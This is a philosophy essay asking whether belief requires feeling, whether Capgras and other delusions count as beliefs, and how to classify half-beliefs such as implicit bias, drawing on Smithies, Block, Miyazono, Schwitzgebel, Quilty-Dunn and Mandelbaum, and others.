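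### Belief with none of the usual effects

Other philosophers think that belief requires feeling. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels argue in *Delusions and Madmen* that a creature could have beliefs even if its states did nothing that beliefs normally do. They are arguing against Lewis, who thinks the role of belief is roughly rational. On his account, creatures with beliefs, or at least the normal members of their kind, must therefore be minimally rational.

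The three philosophers begin with real people who have the Capgras delusion. They think all of these people are disposed to feel convinced of what they say, whether or not they act on it. Next they imagine a man with "super-Capgras" delusion. He feels utterly convinced that his wife is an impostor, but the feeling isn't based on evidence and plays no sensible part in his reasoning, his actions or even his speech. They then extend the disorder to all of his beliefs, and then to a whole species. They end with a Martian who is the only one of his kind. His feelings of conviction are just like ours, but they have a different physical basis and bizarre effects, or none. They claim he still has beliefs.

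Lewis can say that the man with super-Capgras delusion has a belief, because in other people the man's state plays the role of belief. But Lewis can't say this of the solitary Martian, who has no normal companions. The Martian's states might have only one of the five features of belief on Clipp's list, namely that he can't drop them at will. All functionalists should therefore say that he has no beliefs, unless they give that one feature more weight than the other four combined.

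Smithies and his co-authors rely partly on the fact that irrationality comes in degrees, so any cutoff between real patients and the Martian would look arbitrary. This seems to be the weaker part of their case. Baldness also comes in degrees, and any cutoff for it would look arbitrary, but it doesn't follow that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Their stronger claim is that we can imagine the Martian's conviction from the inside, and that it would be odd to say he feels convinced of something he doesn't believe.

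In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies turns this into a theory on which believing something is feeling convinced of it, or being disposed to feel convinced when you think about it. The disposition covers beliefs you aren't currently thinking about. On this view, someone who knew everything a state does but not how it feels could still be missing the fact that decides whether it is a belief.

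His main argument is about what makes people irrational. He borrows the name Karl for a man who feels sure that an impostor has replaced his spouse, despite plenty of evidence against it, and who neither worries nor calls the police. Karl is clearly irrational. It wouldn't be irrational merely to imagine an impostor without evidence, so Karl must be violating the standards that apply to belief. Smithies puts the general argument this way:

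1. All feelings of conviction, and dispositions to have them, are subject to the rational standards that govern belief.
2. Any mental state that is subject to those standards is a belief.
3. So all feelings of conviction, and dispositions to have them, are beliefs.

A functionalist will probably reject the second premise. She could say that conviction normally accompanies belief, and that we criticize Karl's feeling because it occurs without the evidence and conduct that ought to go with it, just as we can criticize a fire alarm for ringing when there is no fire without supposing that the ringing is a fire. Smithies would reply that this makes the standards for feelings seem to duplicate the standards for belief, without explaining why there should be two sets.

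Another question is what makes the Martian's feeling a conviction about one thing and not another. Functionalists can appeal to a state's usual causes and effects, but the Martian's states have no sensible pattern of either. Smithies thinks that being convinced of one thing feels different from being convinced of another, and that this difference largely determines what a conviction is about, perhaps together with causal links to the outside world. Someone who doubts that feelings differ so finely will find the Martian hard to imagine.

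The table compares three views. Its second row describes a Rudolfo who behaves the same but has no experiences at all.

| Creature | Functionalists who leave feelings out of the role | Schwitzgebel | Smithies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolfo | Believes | Believes | Believes |
| Rudolfo without experiences | Believes | In-between at best | Doesn't believe |
| Solitary mad Martian | Doesn't believe | In-between at best | Believes |

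All three views agree about the original Rudolfo, so the ease of that case doesn't favor any of them. Philosophers disagree about the other two cases even though they know exactly the same things about the creatures. This disagreement could be semantic resistance, with each philosopher giving a different weight to feeling. But Smithies would say that his opponents have overlooked what belief is.

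### Commander Data

The same disagreement is sharper for consciousness. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) asks whether Commander Data, a humanlike android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is conscious. Block supposes that Data's inner states have all the causes and effects that common sense attributes to ours, but that the machinery underneath is fundamentally different, perhaps etched silicon chips.

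Block thinks that Data's likeness to us is some reason to believe he is conscious, but that further discoveries could cancel this reason. For example, we might learn that the state that plays the role of pain in Data only regulates a gland in humans, and that we never feel it. Block then stipulates that Data has no such suspicious features. The remaining difference is that Data is made differently, which doesn't show that he lacks consciousness. According to Block, we have no good grounds for an answer and no idea what such grounds would look like.

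An experiment might seem to help. In humans, perceived brightness follows a power law:

perceived brightness = (light energy)ᵏ

Other senses follow laws of the same form with different values of k. Data's senses might not, but that would count against his being conscious only if the law applies to consciousness itself and not just to human nerves. To find that out, researchers would already need to know whether creatures like Data are conscious.

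Block is content with Kim's separate sciences of thought for humans and machines. He sees a difficulty with consciousness that he doesn't see with thought, because he thinks two creatures who feel alike share something real, whatever we call it.

Block reports that Hartry Field and David Papineau gave a deflationary reply. On their view, people's concept of consciousness is grounded in creatures built like themselves. If there is nothing nonphysical to discover, it may be unsettled whether the word applies to a creature built very differently, just as we might have to decide whether to call some alien material "wood". "Conscious" might name the role that Data shares with us, or the states that realize that role in humans, which he lacks. If nothing in the way people use the word favors either reading, then the hesitation about Data comes from the word's unsettled meaning rather than from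 a missing fact about him.

Block allows that consciousness might have borderline cases, such as fish, but he thinks Data's case is different and uses the idea of coining a new word to show why. He takes an example from Gareth Evans about an Arctic people's word for the whale oil they use every day. There may be no answer to whether the word also covers a petroleum product that looks and works the same. The oil company can avoid the problem by selling "oily stuff", which means anything that looks and works like oil. But if we introduce "consciousish" and stipulate that it doesn't depend on any hidden physical structure, we can still ask whether Data's state feels the same as ours. Block thinks this question would remain whatever word we invented.

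Chalmers's method of replacing a disputed word would then work less well for "conscious" than for "belief". Papineau could answer that "feels the same" is unsettled just as "conscious" was, and that Block has only moved the problem to a different phrase. Block would have to claim that we know what feeling is from our own experience, without relying on any role or realizer. Smithies needs to make the same claim about conviction.

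If Smithies is right, Block's problem about consciousness is also a problem about belief. In the episode that Block discusses, a court must decide whether someone who doesn't know how to put Data back together may take him apart. Smithies would need to know whether Data can feel convinced that he is in danger before saying whether he believes it. A functionalist who leaves feelings out of the role of belief could say that Data believes it, even if nobody ever finds out whether he is afraid.

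## Is the dispute over whether delusions are beliefs about facts or about words?

Philosophers can stipulate how an android or a Martian works, but not how a real patient does. In 2007 Lucchelli and Spinnler published the case of "Fred", who said that an identical double had replaced his wife, Wilma. As Clipp retells it, Fred once searched the streets for the real Wilma and looked relieved to find her at home when he got back. Another time he urged the double to come with him to report Wilma's disappearance. But sometimes he insisted that the woman in his house was a double and didn't seem to mind, treating her kindly and even flirting with her. At other times he neither mentioned a double nor acted as if there were one.

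Fred had the Capgras delusion, like the woman whose doctors can't decide what she believes. The table compares his delusion with typical beliefs and imaginings on the five features Clipp uses.

| Feature | Belief | Imagining | Fred's delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to evidence | Yes | No | Mostly not |
| Starts and stops at will | No | Yes | No |
| Guides action | Yes | Within make-believe | Sometimes |
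| Coheres with other beliefs | Yes | Not necessarily | Mostly not |
| Works the same in every setting | Yes | No | Unknown |

Other considerations favor calling it a belief. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines a delusion as a false belief that someone holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary. Patients usually describe their delusions as beliefs too. Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014), in *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions*, add that there need be nothing pathological about merely imagining such a thing, since healthy people can imagine all sorts of strange possibilities. (Doxasticism is the view that delusions are beliefs.)

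### The causal role argument

Philosophers who deny that delusions are beliefs rely mainly on a short argument:

1. Many delusions do not play the role of belief.
2. A mental state is a belief only if it plays that role.
3. So many delusions are not beliefs.

The conclusion doesn't cover every delusion. Some people with persecutory delusions fear their supposed enemies and avoid places that seem dangerous, much as anyone with real enemies would.

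The claim that a belief must play the role of belief means here that it must do so in the patient, not just in people generally. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Mad Belief?*, supports this with an imaginary woman called Daiyu, who supposedly believes that most pearls are white, a belief she acquired by watching the sun set over the Pacific for four seconds. She says that most pearls are black, and she wouldn't think of recommending pearls to a friend who wanted white jewelry. Instead, the supposed belief makes her flush on the left side when she is on the telephone, and say "seventeen" when someone asks her for a number between one and twenty. Schwitzgebel thinks Daiyu doesn't believe that most pearls are white, whatever the same state may do in other people.

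Schwitzgebel suspects that some people with delusions fall between Daiyu and an ordinary believer. If Fred is one of them, we can report what he says and does without adding that he believes the delusion or that he doesn't.

Miyazono and Bortolotti find no good argument that a belief must play the role of belief. Someone might argue that we learn what people believe from the effects of their beliefs, so we could never identify a belief that lacked its usual effects. They answer that a broken thermometer makes the temperature of a room hard to discover but doesn't change it. The comparison shows that the usual effects could be mere evidence of belief, but it doesn't make Daiyu seem any more like a believer.

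### If delusions are not beliefs, what are they?

Gregory Currie proposes that delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, explains that on this account a man with the Capgras delusion only imagines that his wife is an impostor, but believes that he believes it. His false belief is about his own attitude, not his wife. This would explain why he sounds sincere yet does so little about the supposed impostor.

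However, people are usually good at keeping track of what they are imagining. In an experiment Clipp describes, adults having a pretend picnic with children took a real bite out of a Playdough cookie. The children were surprised, which suggests they had known all along that it was Playdough. If Fred's delusion is an imagining, he has lost an ability that small children have. Currie can accept this, since he thinks the patient fails to monitor his own thoughts properly.

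Richard Dub thinks that delusions are acceptances. Accepting a claim means adopting it as a policy for what one says and how one reasons, and people can do this for practical reasons. A lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Dub thinks that abnormally powerful feelings produce the patient's acceptance, rather than a choice like the lawyer's, which would explain why evidence has so little effect on it.

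### Excuses for not acting

Other philosophers question whether delusions really fail to play the role of belief. Miyazono and Bortolotti point out that some patients act on their delusions even when doing so seriously harms them. One man thought he had a second head, which belonged to his wife's gynecologist. He tried to attack it with an axe, then shot at it, and was hospitalized with gunshot wounds. When patients don't act, they may lack motivation rather than conviction. People with schizophrenia are often depressed, have muted emotions and doubt their ability to carry out plans, and any of these could stop someone from acting on an ordinary belief. This explanation is less convincing for delusions that follow a brain injury, where Tony Stone and Andrew Young thought a mismatch between words and actions might be typical.

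In *Delusion and Doxasticism*, Noordhof defends a more general version of this reply. He defines belief mainly by how it motivates action, and he allows for "excusing conditions" in which it doesn't have its usual effects. For example, a man who believes that a gun is unloaded may still refuse £5 to point it at his head and pull the trigger. The stakes excuse his refusal, so he can still count as believing it. A man with the Capgras delusion may have excuses too. His wife looks wrong to him but still sounds like his wife, and everyone around him says that she is. He rejects this evidence, but it may distract him from thinking about what has happened to his real wife.

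Noordhof also thinks critics exaggerate how little patients act on their delusions. One man took his wife for a former colleague he disliked. He was willing to leave the hospital and let her look after him, which seems odd if he believed she was the colleague. But when she tried to kiss him, he brandished his walking stick, and he later explained that his wife wouldn't have liked another woman kissing him. Nearly a fifth of people with delusions about someone's identity act violently because of those delusions.

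Almost any failure to act could be excused, which is a problem, so Tumulty distinguishes an excuse from an explanation of why a disposition is missing. Someone planning a surprise party has an excuse for keeping quiet about it in front of the guest of honor, because she still has the disposition to talk about it and would do so if he left the room. A man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may no longer have any disposition to say what he believes, in which case the vow explains why the disposition is missing.

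Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie suggest that some patients don't act on their delusions because they fear that doctors will commit them to a psychiatric hospital. If this fear stops the woman with the Capgras delusion from looking for her husband, she is like the party planner, and she would start looking if the fear went away. If she still wouldn't look, Noordhof needs a different excuse for her. Her doctors might learn whether fear is stopping her by reassuring her and watching what she does.

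Marga Reimer compares delusions to penguins, which are very unusual birds but still birds. Bayne (2011) replies in *Delusions as Doxastic States* that an opponent could compare them to whales, which look like fish but aren't. Neither comparison helps much until we know which features of belief are essential. Bayne suggests that a state is a belief if it is subject to certain standards, such as truth and consistency, whether or not it meets them. But he admits that this may make delusions even harder to classify, and that for some of them there may be "no fact of the matter".

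### Malfunctioning beliefs

Miyazono, in *Delusions as Malfunctioning Beliefs*, thinks a theory of belief shouldn't leave so much undecided. He accepts that many delusions don't play the role of belief, but maintains that they are beliefs anyway. A heart that can't pump blood is still a heart, because hearts are for pumping blood. In the same way, a delusion could be a belief that fails to do what beliefs are for.

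What an organ is for depends on its history. On a simple version of this idea, a heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favored its ancestors for pumping blood. But Fred's belief about Wilma, if he has one, has no ancestors. Miyazono and Bortolotti solve this problem by assigning functions to the mechanisms that produce and use beliefs. They start from Frank Ramsey's description of a belief as a map by which we steer, which suggests that beliefs are for representing the world fairly accurately and for guiding action. Fred's delusion then counts as a belief if two hypotheses are true:

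- The same mechanisms that produce ordinary beliefs produced his delusion.
- The same mechanisms that use ordinary beliefs use his delusion.

These mechanisms may be damaged, just as a diseased kidney is still a kidney.

Miyazono and Bortolotti consider the hypothesis about production very likely. In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that people with the Capgras delusion recognize faces but don't have the usual emotional response to familiar ones, because the connection between face recognition and the autonomic nervous system is broken. Later measurements supported this. Patients' skin responses to faces were weak and no stronger for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones. So the delusion seems to be a response to a strange experience, and belief-producing mechanisms normally form beliefs in response to experience. We can infer much less from this evidence about which mechanisms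 use the delusion once the patient has it.

Miyazono's view is structured much like Lewis's account of the madman, whose state is pain because of what it does in other people. Both philosophers look beyond the individual, so both can say that a patient has a belief even if it plays hardly any of a belief's usual causal role. But Lewis looks at what the same state typically does in a population, while Miyazono looks at what the relevant mechanisms evolved to do. Miyazono objects that on Lewis's view a nuclear war could make the survivors' delusions stop being beliefs. Lewis can reply, as with the story of the madman's killing spree, that the population includes people in the past. Miyazono's view still has the advantage of relying on evolutionary history, which no later event can change.

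A biological function also differs from a physical kind. Human and insect hearts are physically very different, but both are for pumping. If an exact copy of a human heart came together by accident, it would belong to the same physical kind as the original but would have no ancestors, so on this definition it wouldn't be for anything. Likewise, if an exact copy of Fred came together by accident, Miyazono's definition would imply that the copy had no beliefs. Lewis could count the copy as human and say he has the same beliefs as Fred.

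Clipp objects that a surgeon can recognize a failed heart by its appearance and position, whereas we identify beliefs mainly by what they do. Clipp also doubts that the mechanisms for belief are separate from those for imagining. If the two share mechanisms, tracing Fred's delusion to those mechanisms wouldn't show whether it was a malfunctioning belief or a malfunctioning imagining.

Noordhof asks why a faulty mechanism for producing beliefs should produce faulty beliefs and not something else. I think this objection is harder to answer. Kidneys sometimes produce stones, but we wouldn't call a kidney stone malfunctioning urine. Miyazono can reply that his definition also requires the mechanisms that use beliefs to use the delusion, but there is less evidence for the hypothesis that they do.

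### Do the two sides disagree about anything but a word?

Clipp thinks the debate about delusions is largely verbal, because the two sides agree about what delusions are like and differ mainly over whether to call them beliefs. Lisa Bortolotti, who says delusions are beliefs, agrees with Dub that they resist evidence and with Currie that they often fail to guide action. She thinks everyday beliefs have the same faults to a lesser degree, while Dub and Currie use another name for states with faults this large. Clipp applies Chalmers's test, which bans the disputed word, and doubts the two sides would have much left to argue about without it.

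Even people who agree that delusions are beliefs may not mean the same thing. Miyazono distinguishes what kind of state a patient is in from whether others should ascribe a belief to her based on her behavior. He is mainly interested in the patient's state. Bortolotti's 2010 book is about ascription and mostly leaves aside what beliefs are. Surveys of how ordinary people describe patients bear more directly on Bortolotti's question than on Miyazono's.

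Clipp wants to replace the label with a better description, and begins with Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds. Boyd held that a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. A member of the kind doesn't need to have all of them. Belief seems to fit this theory, since its features support one another. For example, a state that responds to evidence is usually a better guide to action.

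Clipp pictures an ordinary belief as a ball at the bottom of a valley, which rolls back after a push. A delusion is more like a metal ball surrounded by magnets that move unpredictably. They can suddenly pull it from the valley of belief into that of imagining, or hold it somewhere between the two. Clipp calls delusions "hetero-dynamic property clusters", meaning that their features are an odd mixture and can change quickly for no obvious reason. This fits Fred well, who searched the streets on one occasion and flirted with the double on another. But Clipp develops the account mainly from two published cases and doesn't claim to know what the magnets represent.

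### What further research could settle

I think Clipp underestimates how much the two sides disagree. They may agree about what patients say and do, but they explain it differently, and they can state their explanations without using the word "belief". The table shows roughly what each explanation leads us to expect.

| Who proposes it | Why the patient says there is an impostor | What we should expect |
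|---|---|---|
| Currie | She has lost track of what she is imagining | She stops insisting once she can keep track again |
| Dub | An abnormally strong feeling makes her accept it | Her conviction fades when the feeling does |
| Bortolotti, for schizophrenia | She is convinced but lacks the motivation to act | She acts on it more once her motivation recovers |
| Miyazono | The mechanisms that produce beliefs have gone wrong | The same mechanisms produce ordinary beliefs |

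Suppose treatment relieves a patient's depression but leaves her as convinced as ever, and she begins to search for her husband. This would favor Bortolotti's explanation over Currie's. If she gained the energy to do everything else she wanted but made no effort to find him, Currie's explanation would look better. So the two philosophers seem to disagree about something doctors could observe.

The evidence from treatment so far is less clear. Noordhof notes that some patients respond to cognitive behavioral therapy, and that one man gave up his delusion after someone pointed out that the supposed impostor's ring had his own initials on it. Imaginings don't usually respond to evidence this way. But Currie could reply that a patient who mistakes an imagining for a belief will try to treat it like one.

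Persuasion doesn't always last, either. Clipp describes a man known as DS who, after a head injury, took his father for an impostor. One day his father announced that he was the real father and had sent the impostor away to China. DS accepted this, but his delusion returned a week later.

Brain research has also left important questions open. A weak emotional response to familiar faces can't be the whole cause of the Capgras delusion. Smithies and colleagues cite patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, who have the same weak response but no delusion. Many researchers therefore think a second problem must be involved. *Delusions in the Two-Factor Theory* explains that this problem is supposed to account either for why patients adopt the delusion or for why they keep it despite the evidence against it. Versions of the theory differ on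 what the problem is.

None of this work establishes whether belief and imagining depend on separate mechanisms, or why Fred's delusion came and went. As a proposal for future research, Clipp suggests that the cause might be a poor balance between the default mode network (a group of brain regions active when the mind wanders) and prefrontal mechanisms that help people assess thoughts apart from their immediate context.

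So delusions are a weak test of the four forecasts about what happens when people fully know the realizers, because nobody fully knows them yet. Someone who thinks "belief" works like "water" can say philosophers disagree about Fred only because they are missing facts. But we can ask which philosophers would change their minds if they learned those facts.

Suppose researchers discovered that the mechanisms that produce ordinary beliefs had also produced Fred's delusion and passed it to the mechanisms that use beliefs in planning, but that damage there usually kept it from having any effect. Currie would probably have to give up the idea that Fred was imagining things. Miyazono would say that Fred had a malfunctioning belief, and Lewis could agree if the same state plays the role of belief in other people. Schwitzgebel would have no reason to agree, because he judges belief by how a person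 is disposed to act, feel and reason, and Fred's dispositions would be as mixed as before. The remaining disagreement would be semantic if it was only about which of the known facts should determine whether we use the word "belief". Lewis's own theory predicts this kind of disagreement if ordinary usage doesn't settle whether the state has to play that role in Fred himself.

Porcher recommends that scientists stop asking whether delusions are beliefs and instead study the processes that generate them. He would keep the word "belief" for settings such as therapy and the courts, where people can't easily do without it.

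## Would cognitive science settle the cases where people half believe?

People with no delusion or brain injury can also sincerely say one thing and act as if another were true. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and often defends it in argument. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A clever comment surprises her more from a black student than from a white or Asian one. She also needs more evidence to be convinced that a black job applicant is intelligent. She may know this about herself and try to correct it, though her efforts sometimes turn into condescension. Does she believe that the races are equally intelligent?

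*The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) adds an example from Schwitzgebel's own life. In college he knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Over the years he became unable to recall it, but he could still pick it out from similar names. Then he recognized it less and less reliably, until he could not recognize it at all. He thinks there was no exact moment when he lost the belief.

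Schwitzgebel calls cases where people half believe something "in-between" cases. They are far more common than the Capgras delusion, and psychologists can study them in ordinary volunteers, so science has a better chance of settling them.

### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel thinks that no discovery about Juliet's brain is needed, and *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) explains why. Each belief has a dispositional stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with it. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, some of these are behavioral, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are phenomenal (they concern conscious experience), such as feeling surprised to find no beer there. Others are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely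 enough in the respects that matter. Central dispositions count for more than marginal ones, but no single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and how close the match must be depends on the context.

Some failures to match don't count, because the person has the kind of excuse that Noordhof and Tumulty discuss. As a rough guide, Schwitzgebel suggests that we excuse a failure when we expect it to stay within a narrow range of circumstances. Juliet's bias extends more widely, affecting how she grades, whom she would hire, and how much wit she expects from a cashier.

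It is fair to say that Juliet believes in equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, and fair to say that she doesn't if one black student is advising another about taking her class. Schwitzgebel compares her to his computer, which rarely crashes except after a print job. It is stable enough for his son to play games on, but not for a friend who wants to print a dissertation. Someone who knew exactly when it crashed would have nothing more to learn about whether it was "really" stable. On this view, a scan might explain why Juliet has her dispositions, but it couldn't reveal a further fact about what she believes, because our hesitation is about how to apply the word "believes".

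He discusses five other philosophers (Aaron Zimmerman, Tamar Gendler, David Hunter, Darrell Rowbottom and Brie Gertler) who have given more definite verdicts on people like Juliet, though not on Juliet herself.

| Verdict | Who gives it | Schwitzgebel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| She believes in equality | Zimmerman, Gendler | This leaves out how she treats people |
| She believes in inequality | Hunter | This leaves out what she concludes when she weighs the evidence |
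| She switches between the two | Rowbottom | She can do both at once, as when she undervalues a black student's essay but agrees with its egalitarian conclusion |
| She believes both | Gertler | This is confusing without a list of which reactions fit which belief, and the list is enough by itself |

He adds that functionalists should also expect in-between cases, because a state can fill only part of a role. But his own verdict is partly a recommendation to talk about belief in a way that draws attention to the gap between what people judge and how they live. He doesn't think any metaphysics is factually correct, only that some ways of thinking about the world are better than others, given the facts and our values.

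### Two beliefs in separate stores

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) think Juliet's case has a definite answer, that she believes both things. They are representationalists, who hold that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation of it. They take these representations to have parts, as sentences do. For example, the thought that tigers have stripes and the thought that tigers are orange share a part that stands for tigers.

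Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are also psychofunctionalists. In their view, a representation is a belief rather than a hope because it obeys the laws that govern how people acquire, store and change their beliefs.

They also think that people keep their beliefs in separate stores, or fragments, which can contradict one another. Lewis gave himself as an example. His beliefs about which way Nassau Street and the nearby railroad ran implied that the two were roughly at right angles, but he also believed they were parallel. On this account, Juliet has an egalitarian belief in one fragment, which she uses when she speaks and plans, and a racist belief in another, which drives her quick reactions. Lewis's theory could also imply that she has both beliefs, if she has both of the states that play those two roles in people generally.

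As for the forgotten name, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish losing a representation from losing access to it. Access comes in degrees, since a representation may become slower to retrieve, or available to fewer mental systems or under fewer conditions. So the name could have stayed in memory for decades while becoming harder to reach. Careful tests of recall and recognition would help show what had happened. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, people's hesitation over these cases is epistemic, because the descriptions leave out facts.

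They admit that their view "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what. According to Schwitzgebel, Mandelbaum holds that if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you believe it, even though you immediately reject it and also believe that they aren't. A psychofunctionalist who says this faces the usual objection that they have changed the subject.

Schwitzgebel allows that Juliet may have two contradictory representations, but denies that these would be two contradictory beliefs. The early stages of vision also involve representations that aren't beliefs. He thinks a representation must be broadly integrated with the rest of a person's mind to count as a belief. If each of Juliet's representations is only partly integrated, she is still in between believing and not believing. So even a scan that found both representations would not settle the dispute, unless there is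 independent reason to think that a belief just is a stored representation.

### What the experiments show

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think psychologists have supplied that reason. In a card-sorting study from the 1950s, people who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both groups were picking out the same cards. The difference makes sense if the second group's belief about the task contained extra parts for "not", which take time to process. A dispositionalist can say that the second group was disposed to sort slowly, but that only restates the result.

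Other experiments concern cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith gave people the boring task of turning knobs full circle, a quarter turn at a time. They then paid each person either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the study was fun. Those who got $1 later said they had liked the task more. The proposed explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but those who got $1 seemed to have lied without a good reason, which conflicted with their view of themselves as good people. They resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun, which meant they hadn't lied.

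In a related experiment, people rank a dozen similar items, choose one of two that they ranked close together, and then rank them again. The second time, they rank the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that this happens only when people don't remember their first ranking, and that the effect is considerably larger in people with amnesia who can't form new conscious memories. If so, the beliefs change without any conscious reasoning.

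People also seem to draw inferences unconsciously. In a 2012 study, participants saw sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When a 3 then flashed by too briefly to notice, they responded faster to an 8, but flashing an 8 didn't make them respond faster to a 3. This suggests that the mind was following the form of the sentence, not just associating two numbers.

People who reject a claim because they distrust its source may come to believe it more as time passes. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it hard to see why a disposition would grow stronger if the person never exercised it.

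The card sorting and the unconscious inferences are good evidence that people reason with structured representations. They are less helpful for in-between cases, because none of the participants was known to half believe anything. Dissonance may apply more directly. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a mother who denies that her son smokes marijuana, feels suspicious when he comes home with red eyes, and openly deplores the parenting of a friend whose child smokes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say dissonance theory predicts her harshness, because she believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, and judging her friend relieves the discomfort. But they also say people relieve dissonance in whatever way is easiest, so if she had defended her friend, the theory could probably have explained that too.

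Schwitzgebel's more general reply, which he illustrated with genes and evolution, is that representations may produce belief but aren't what belief consists in. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* compares representations to an imaginary inner switch that makes people extraverted. Even if researchers found such a switch, extraversion could still be the pattern it produces.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this separation. They argue that if representations best explain how beliefs behave, we should accept that beliefs are relations to representations. Their argument depends mostly on this principle, which the experiments can't establish.

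### Does implicit bias respond to evidence?

Racial and gender bias is the best-studied kind of in-between case. Psychologists say that people have an implicit bias when their judgments and reactions favor one group in ways they may not notice or control. Reviewers may rate a résumé lower, for example, when it has a woman's name on it. In one version of the Implicit Association Test, people sort faces and words as quickly as they can, first putting old faces with pleasant words and young faces with unpleasant ones, then the other way around. If people are faster the second time, psychologists treat that as a sign of bias against old people.

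A belief should change in response to relevant evidence and otherwise stay fairly stable. Spaulding (2021), in *Beliefs and biases*, reviews findings that suggest implicit biases do neither. Many methods that reduce bias, such as vividly imagining someone who defies the stereotype, work for only a few hours or days. In one study, people formed the same implicit attitude from a piece of information as from its negation, which is hard to explain if they were reasoning from it. A person's score often changes when they retake a test, and different tests of the same bias correlate only weakly. These last two findings are weaker evidence, since the tests could be unreliable even if the biases are stable.

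On the other side, several experiments have found that implicit biases respond to at least some evidence. Ordinary beliefs can also resist evidence, as when a parent believes that no children are cuter than theirs. Schwitzgebel cites a study in which implicit prejudice against black people fell sharply among people with long exposure to Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. That result fits either view, because months of watching a capable black candidate could change people's habits as well as give them evidence.

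Gendler concludes that implicit biases belong to a separate kind of mental state, which she calls alief. Beliefs change when the evidence changes, while aliefs change when habits do. A hiker on a sturdy transparent platform over the Grand Canyon may tremble while sincerely denying any fear. On Gendler's account, the hiker believes the platform is safe but has an alief that it isn't. Likewise, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs.

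Schwitzgebel thinks this makes the two sides of Juliet's mind look more different than they are. Habits often respond to evidence. Someone who has started parking in a new lot may head toward it without thinking when he leaves the office. Sincere judgments can also be hard to change. Juliet's belief in equality is tied to her politics, and she might be slow to give it up even if the evidence turned against it.

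Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, objects that reasons like Gendler's would justify adding all sorts of new mental states. Philosophers already distinguish what people consciously accept, what they believe explicitly, what they believe without having put it into words, and states that help to produce beliefs without being beliefs. Before adding alief to the list, Thompson wants to see a case that none of these can explain. Thompson doesn't think a conflict between what someone professes and what she implicitly believes is mysterious enough to require a new state. This objection puts the burden of proof on Gendler but doesn't show that she is wrong. She could respond with evidence that quick reactions and considered judgments reliably change in different ways. The study of negated information provides some, but the evidence that some biases respond to reasons counts against such a difference.

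Spaulding thinks both sides are trying to decide too early whether biases are beliefs. Those who deny it don't know exactly what the biases represent, so they can't tell which evidence ought to change them. Those who accept it usually loosen the definition of belief. But a main reason for calling something a belief is to judge whether it is rational and predict what the person will do, and a looser definition makes both harder.

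For example, an association between women and empathy could be any of three things. Empathy might simply come to mind when someone thinks of women, in which case a small change of context could remove the association. Or the person might represent most women as empathetic, in which case statistics should affect the bias. Or she might take empathy to explain why many women become mentors and caregivers. Statistics alone might not weaken this third kind of bias, but learning that many women do these things without being especially empathetic should. A researcher who showed her only statistics could wrongly conclude that her bias didn't respond to evidence. Existing tests aren't designed to tell the three apart.

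Juliet's bias could also be any of these, and finding out which would be real progress. If unflattering associations merely come to mind, few people would call them a belief. If she uses a racist idea to explain how her students perform, and gives it up when a better explanation comes along, it looks much more like one. But Spaulding deliberately leaves aside how stable or responsive to evidence a state must be to count as a belief. People who agreed about what Juliet's bias represents could still disagree about these requirements.

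### How many beliefs about beer?

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, a chapter published in 2026, Schwitzgebel (2023) raises three problems for a strong version of representationalism. On this view, believing something normally requires a stored representation with exactly that content, the representation is either present or absent, and specific representations cause specific actions.

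The first problem is the number of representations this would take. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), a chapter excerpt, gives the example of Cynthia, who has beer in her fridge. She believes, among other things, that there are a few bottles, that there are fewer than 100, and that there is cheap beer in the kitchen. If her beliefs about the beer can vary in nine respects, such as location, price and brand, with ten options for each, she has a billion of them. Storing even 1 percent would take ten million representations.

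Representationalists usually reply that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest, which they call tacit beliefs. But people can quickly derive things they don't yet believe. Anyone who knows the trick of adding up the digits can work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but most people presumably had no belief about it until they did the sum. Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone could find out which of Cynthia's beliefs are core.

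Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give a bolder answer: people literally believe only what they have stored. They also propose a test. Other things being equal, retrieving a stored belief should be quicker than making an inference, so someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127. They acknowledge that other things often aren't equal, since an old password can take a long time to remember. Schwitzgebel thinks such differences would be too hard to separate from the time it takes to understand the sentences. His objection casts doubt on the test, but not on the claim that people store some beliefs and infer others. A separate problem with the bolder answer is that it implies Cynthia may not believe she has fewer than 100 beers, although she would bet her house on it.

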